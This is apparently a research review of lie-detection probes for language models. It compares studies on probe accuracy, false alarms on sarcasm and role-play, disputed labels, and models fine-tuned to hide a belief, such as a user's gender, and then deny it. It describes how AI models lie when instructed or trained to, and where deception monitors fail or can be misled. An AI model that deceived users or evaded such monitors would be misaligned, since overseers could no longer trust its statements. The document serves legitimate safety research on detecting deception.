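### A probe trained on conflicting instructions

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, including negated statements. They then added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted each answer in turn, labelling "Yes" as honest and "No" as dishonest. In these examples, the honest answer disobeys the instruction and is also much less likely, since the models put over 99% of the two answers' combined probability on the wrong one.

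The new probe scored 0.980 on Llama with the original prompts and 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. It scored at least 0.900 on the persona data for all three models, and its lowest score on the reversed sets was 0.988.

The conflicting instructions account for only part of the improvement. The earlier probe, trained on statements alone, scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Using activations from the token that ends the reply instead of the last word of the statement raised the score to 0.898. Adding a chat format made little difference (0.885), and adding the conflicting instructions raised the score to about 0.975. On the compliance set, however, those instructions raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

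The perfect scores on the reversed sets are weak evidence that the new probe is a good lie detector. Its training examples contain much the same conflict between truth and instruction as the compliance set, and the researchers say the result should not be a big surprise. The persona results are stronger evidence because the probe had not been trained on personas, but in those cases too, the true answer is unlikely and breaks the instruction.

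A probe can also pass all three tests and still fail on other cases. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the tests, but only 0.171 on the personas under a shared prompt. The researchers infer that there are probably other cues still to be found. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard, and its overall score of 0.900 was lower than the 0.934 of the probe trained on two replies to the same prompt.

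The persona questions all have well-established answers, and the researchers discarded those that the ordinary assistant got wrong. The new probe may therefore be good at detecting statements that contradict common knowledge. This ability is useful, but it is weak evidence that the probe would detect a lie about a model's own plans.

### False alarms on harmless falsehoods

Gupta and colleagues tested whether two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama 3.3 70B would flag harmless falsehoods. One probe came from the instruction recipe and the other from role-play scenes. In the test cases, the model was sarcastic, played a game of "Wrong Answers Only", recited a student's invented excuse as an actor, or translated a deceptive line into Spanish. The researchers labelled all the responses honest, so every flag counted as a false positive.

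Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic replies, game answers and recitals. They flagged fewer than 36% of the paraphrases, the translations and the replies in the voice of a visiting alien. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the replies in the voice of a medieval peasant, but the instruction probe flagged only 4%.

A monitor with such false-positive rates would be useless wherever people write fiction or joke with a model. The rates depend on the threshold, though, and a stricter threshold, like the one that followed from Cooney and colleagues' correction, would flag fewer harmless replies. The low rate for the alien may also mean little, because in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, which leaves no falsehood to flag.

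The translations are more informative. They repeat deceptive lines in full, but the probes did not flag most of them, so these probes do not respond to every deceptive sentence. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, false information or the topic of deception, and caution that other probes may behave differently.

### Whether a flat-earther is lying

The two studies label falsehoods told in character in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician who states a falsehood as lying, so a probe should flag it, while Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant who does the same as honest, so a probe should not. The role-play probe's 96% flag rate on the peasant would be excellent sensitivity under the first rule but is a terrible false-positive rate under the second.

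Von Klinski and colleagues compare each answer with the model's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. This assumes that the assistant's view is still the right standard when the model plays another character. They defend this on safety grounds, arguing that a user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it.

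Gupta and colleagues assume in their labeling that deception requires an intent to mislead, which a merely ignorant character lacks. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, and they note that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. Under their definition, labeling the flat-earther's answer requires knowing what the model believes while playing the part.

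The choice of label can reverse a result. If an evaluator labeled lies according to the persona's beliefs, the two groups under the shared persona prompt would swap labels, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score would change from 0.328 to 0.672 on Llama and from 0.171 to 0.829 on Gemma 4. The probe may detect something close to lying in this sense, because a committed flat-earther who says the Earth is round has lied.

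The situations also differ, so both labels are reasonable. In many of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the user asks for the joke or the character and knows what to expect. In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the persona is in the system prompt, which users often can't see, and the user asks a plain factual question. A company that wants to keep misinformation from its users should flag false answers to those factual questions, while a developer looking for models that deceive their overseers would mostly want to ignore the jokes and characters that users asked for.

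### Lies that models were not instructed to tell

In all of these tests, an instruction or a role prompted the falsehood. A model might also lie because of its training, without being told to. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both kinds of lie. One group of its models learned to assume that every user has a particular gender and to deny knowing it. According to Cooney and colleagues, two established kinds of detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

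Such a score could mean that the detectors failed or that the models were not lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex without any sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to hide something, and for most of them found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

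They also checked the labels in the part of Liars' Bench that uses WMDP questions. In that part, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly under several neutral wordings but wrongly when the prompt stresses potential harm. A language model disputed the official answer for 34% of the replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. If it was right about the 34% and those replies were not lies, a perfect detector would be scored as missing about a third of the lies, and its balanced accuracy could not exceed 0.83.

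To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One model translated a user's sentence into French with feminine endings because it believed the user was female, then said it knew nothing about the user's gender. The honest contrast cases were similar questions about topics where the model had nothing to hide, such as the user's age.

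The table compares the detectors' median scores on these models with their scores when system prompts told the original models to lie. One detector follows a reply with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and checks the probabilities of the answers for patterns.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
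| Goldowsky-Dill's instruction recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies. The first two detectors still ranked lies above honest answers about three quarters of the time, but the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary replies, and it was in the wrong place for these models.

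The instructions may also have made the prompted lies easier to detect, because every honest answer followed a prompt encouraging honesty and every lie followed one encouraging lying. Cooney and colleagues also tested a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been trained to lie. They gave it a system prompt to keep the user's gender secret, so the same prompt came before its lies and its honest answers. The instruction recipe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, as one would expect if the probe relied on differences between instructions, though a secret about a user is also a different kind of lie from a false fact. The "Did you lie?" probe got 0.85, which suggests that its weaker results elsewhere came from training the model to lie.

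A language model that judged the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which made the cases easier for this judge. This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A verified set therefore leaves out lies that no available method can reveal, and detectors may well do worse on those.

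*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from testing detectors on the answers of censored models. Asking the same model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline, and probes were an effective alternative that took little compute. But self-reports are less reliable in some models than in others. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, and it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

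### Separate probes for separate kinds of deception

A single probe may be the wrong goal if deception comes in several kinds. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including evasion, forgery and concealment, and trained a probe for each on Gemma 2 9B. The probe trained with the standard instructions averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best other probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

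The biggest gain came on a set of MASK questions, some of which make the model a spokesperson with a reason to lie. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The standard probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. For example, it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave as a Boeing spokesperson. The probe may again have been responding to the compliance cue, since the truthful answer went against the role.

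The average of 0.797 is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing their test scores. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so luck doesn't explain the whole gain. However, both halves share the same surface cues.

They also generated new test data for each kind of deception. The probe matched to that kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight, so the probes are less specialised than their names suggest.

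Natarajan and colleagues use probes trained on part of each test dataset to estimate the best achievable performance. On nine of the ten datasets, the probes scored at least 0.993 on the remaining data. But surface cues could also produce such scores, so the real limit may be lower.

To choose a probe, a developer also has to know which kind of deception to expect. Running all 16 would avoid that choice but produce more false alarms. If each probe flagged 1% of honest replies and their errors were independent, the 16 together would flag about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Many of the probes' scores are strongly correlated, so the actual figure would probably be lower, but the correlation would also limit how many extra lies they caught.
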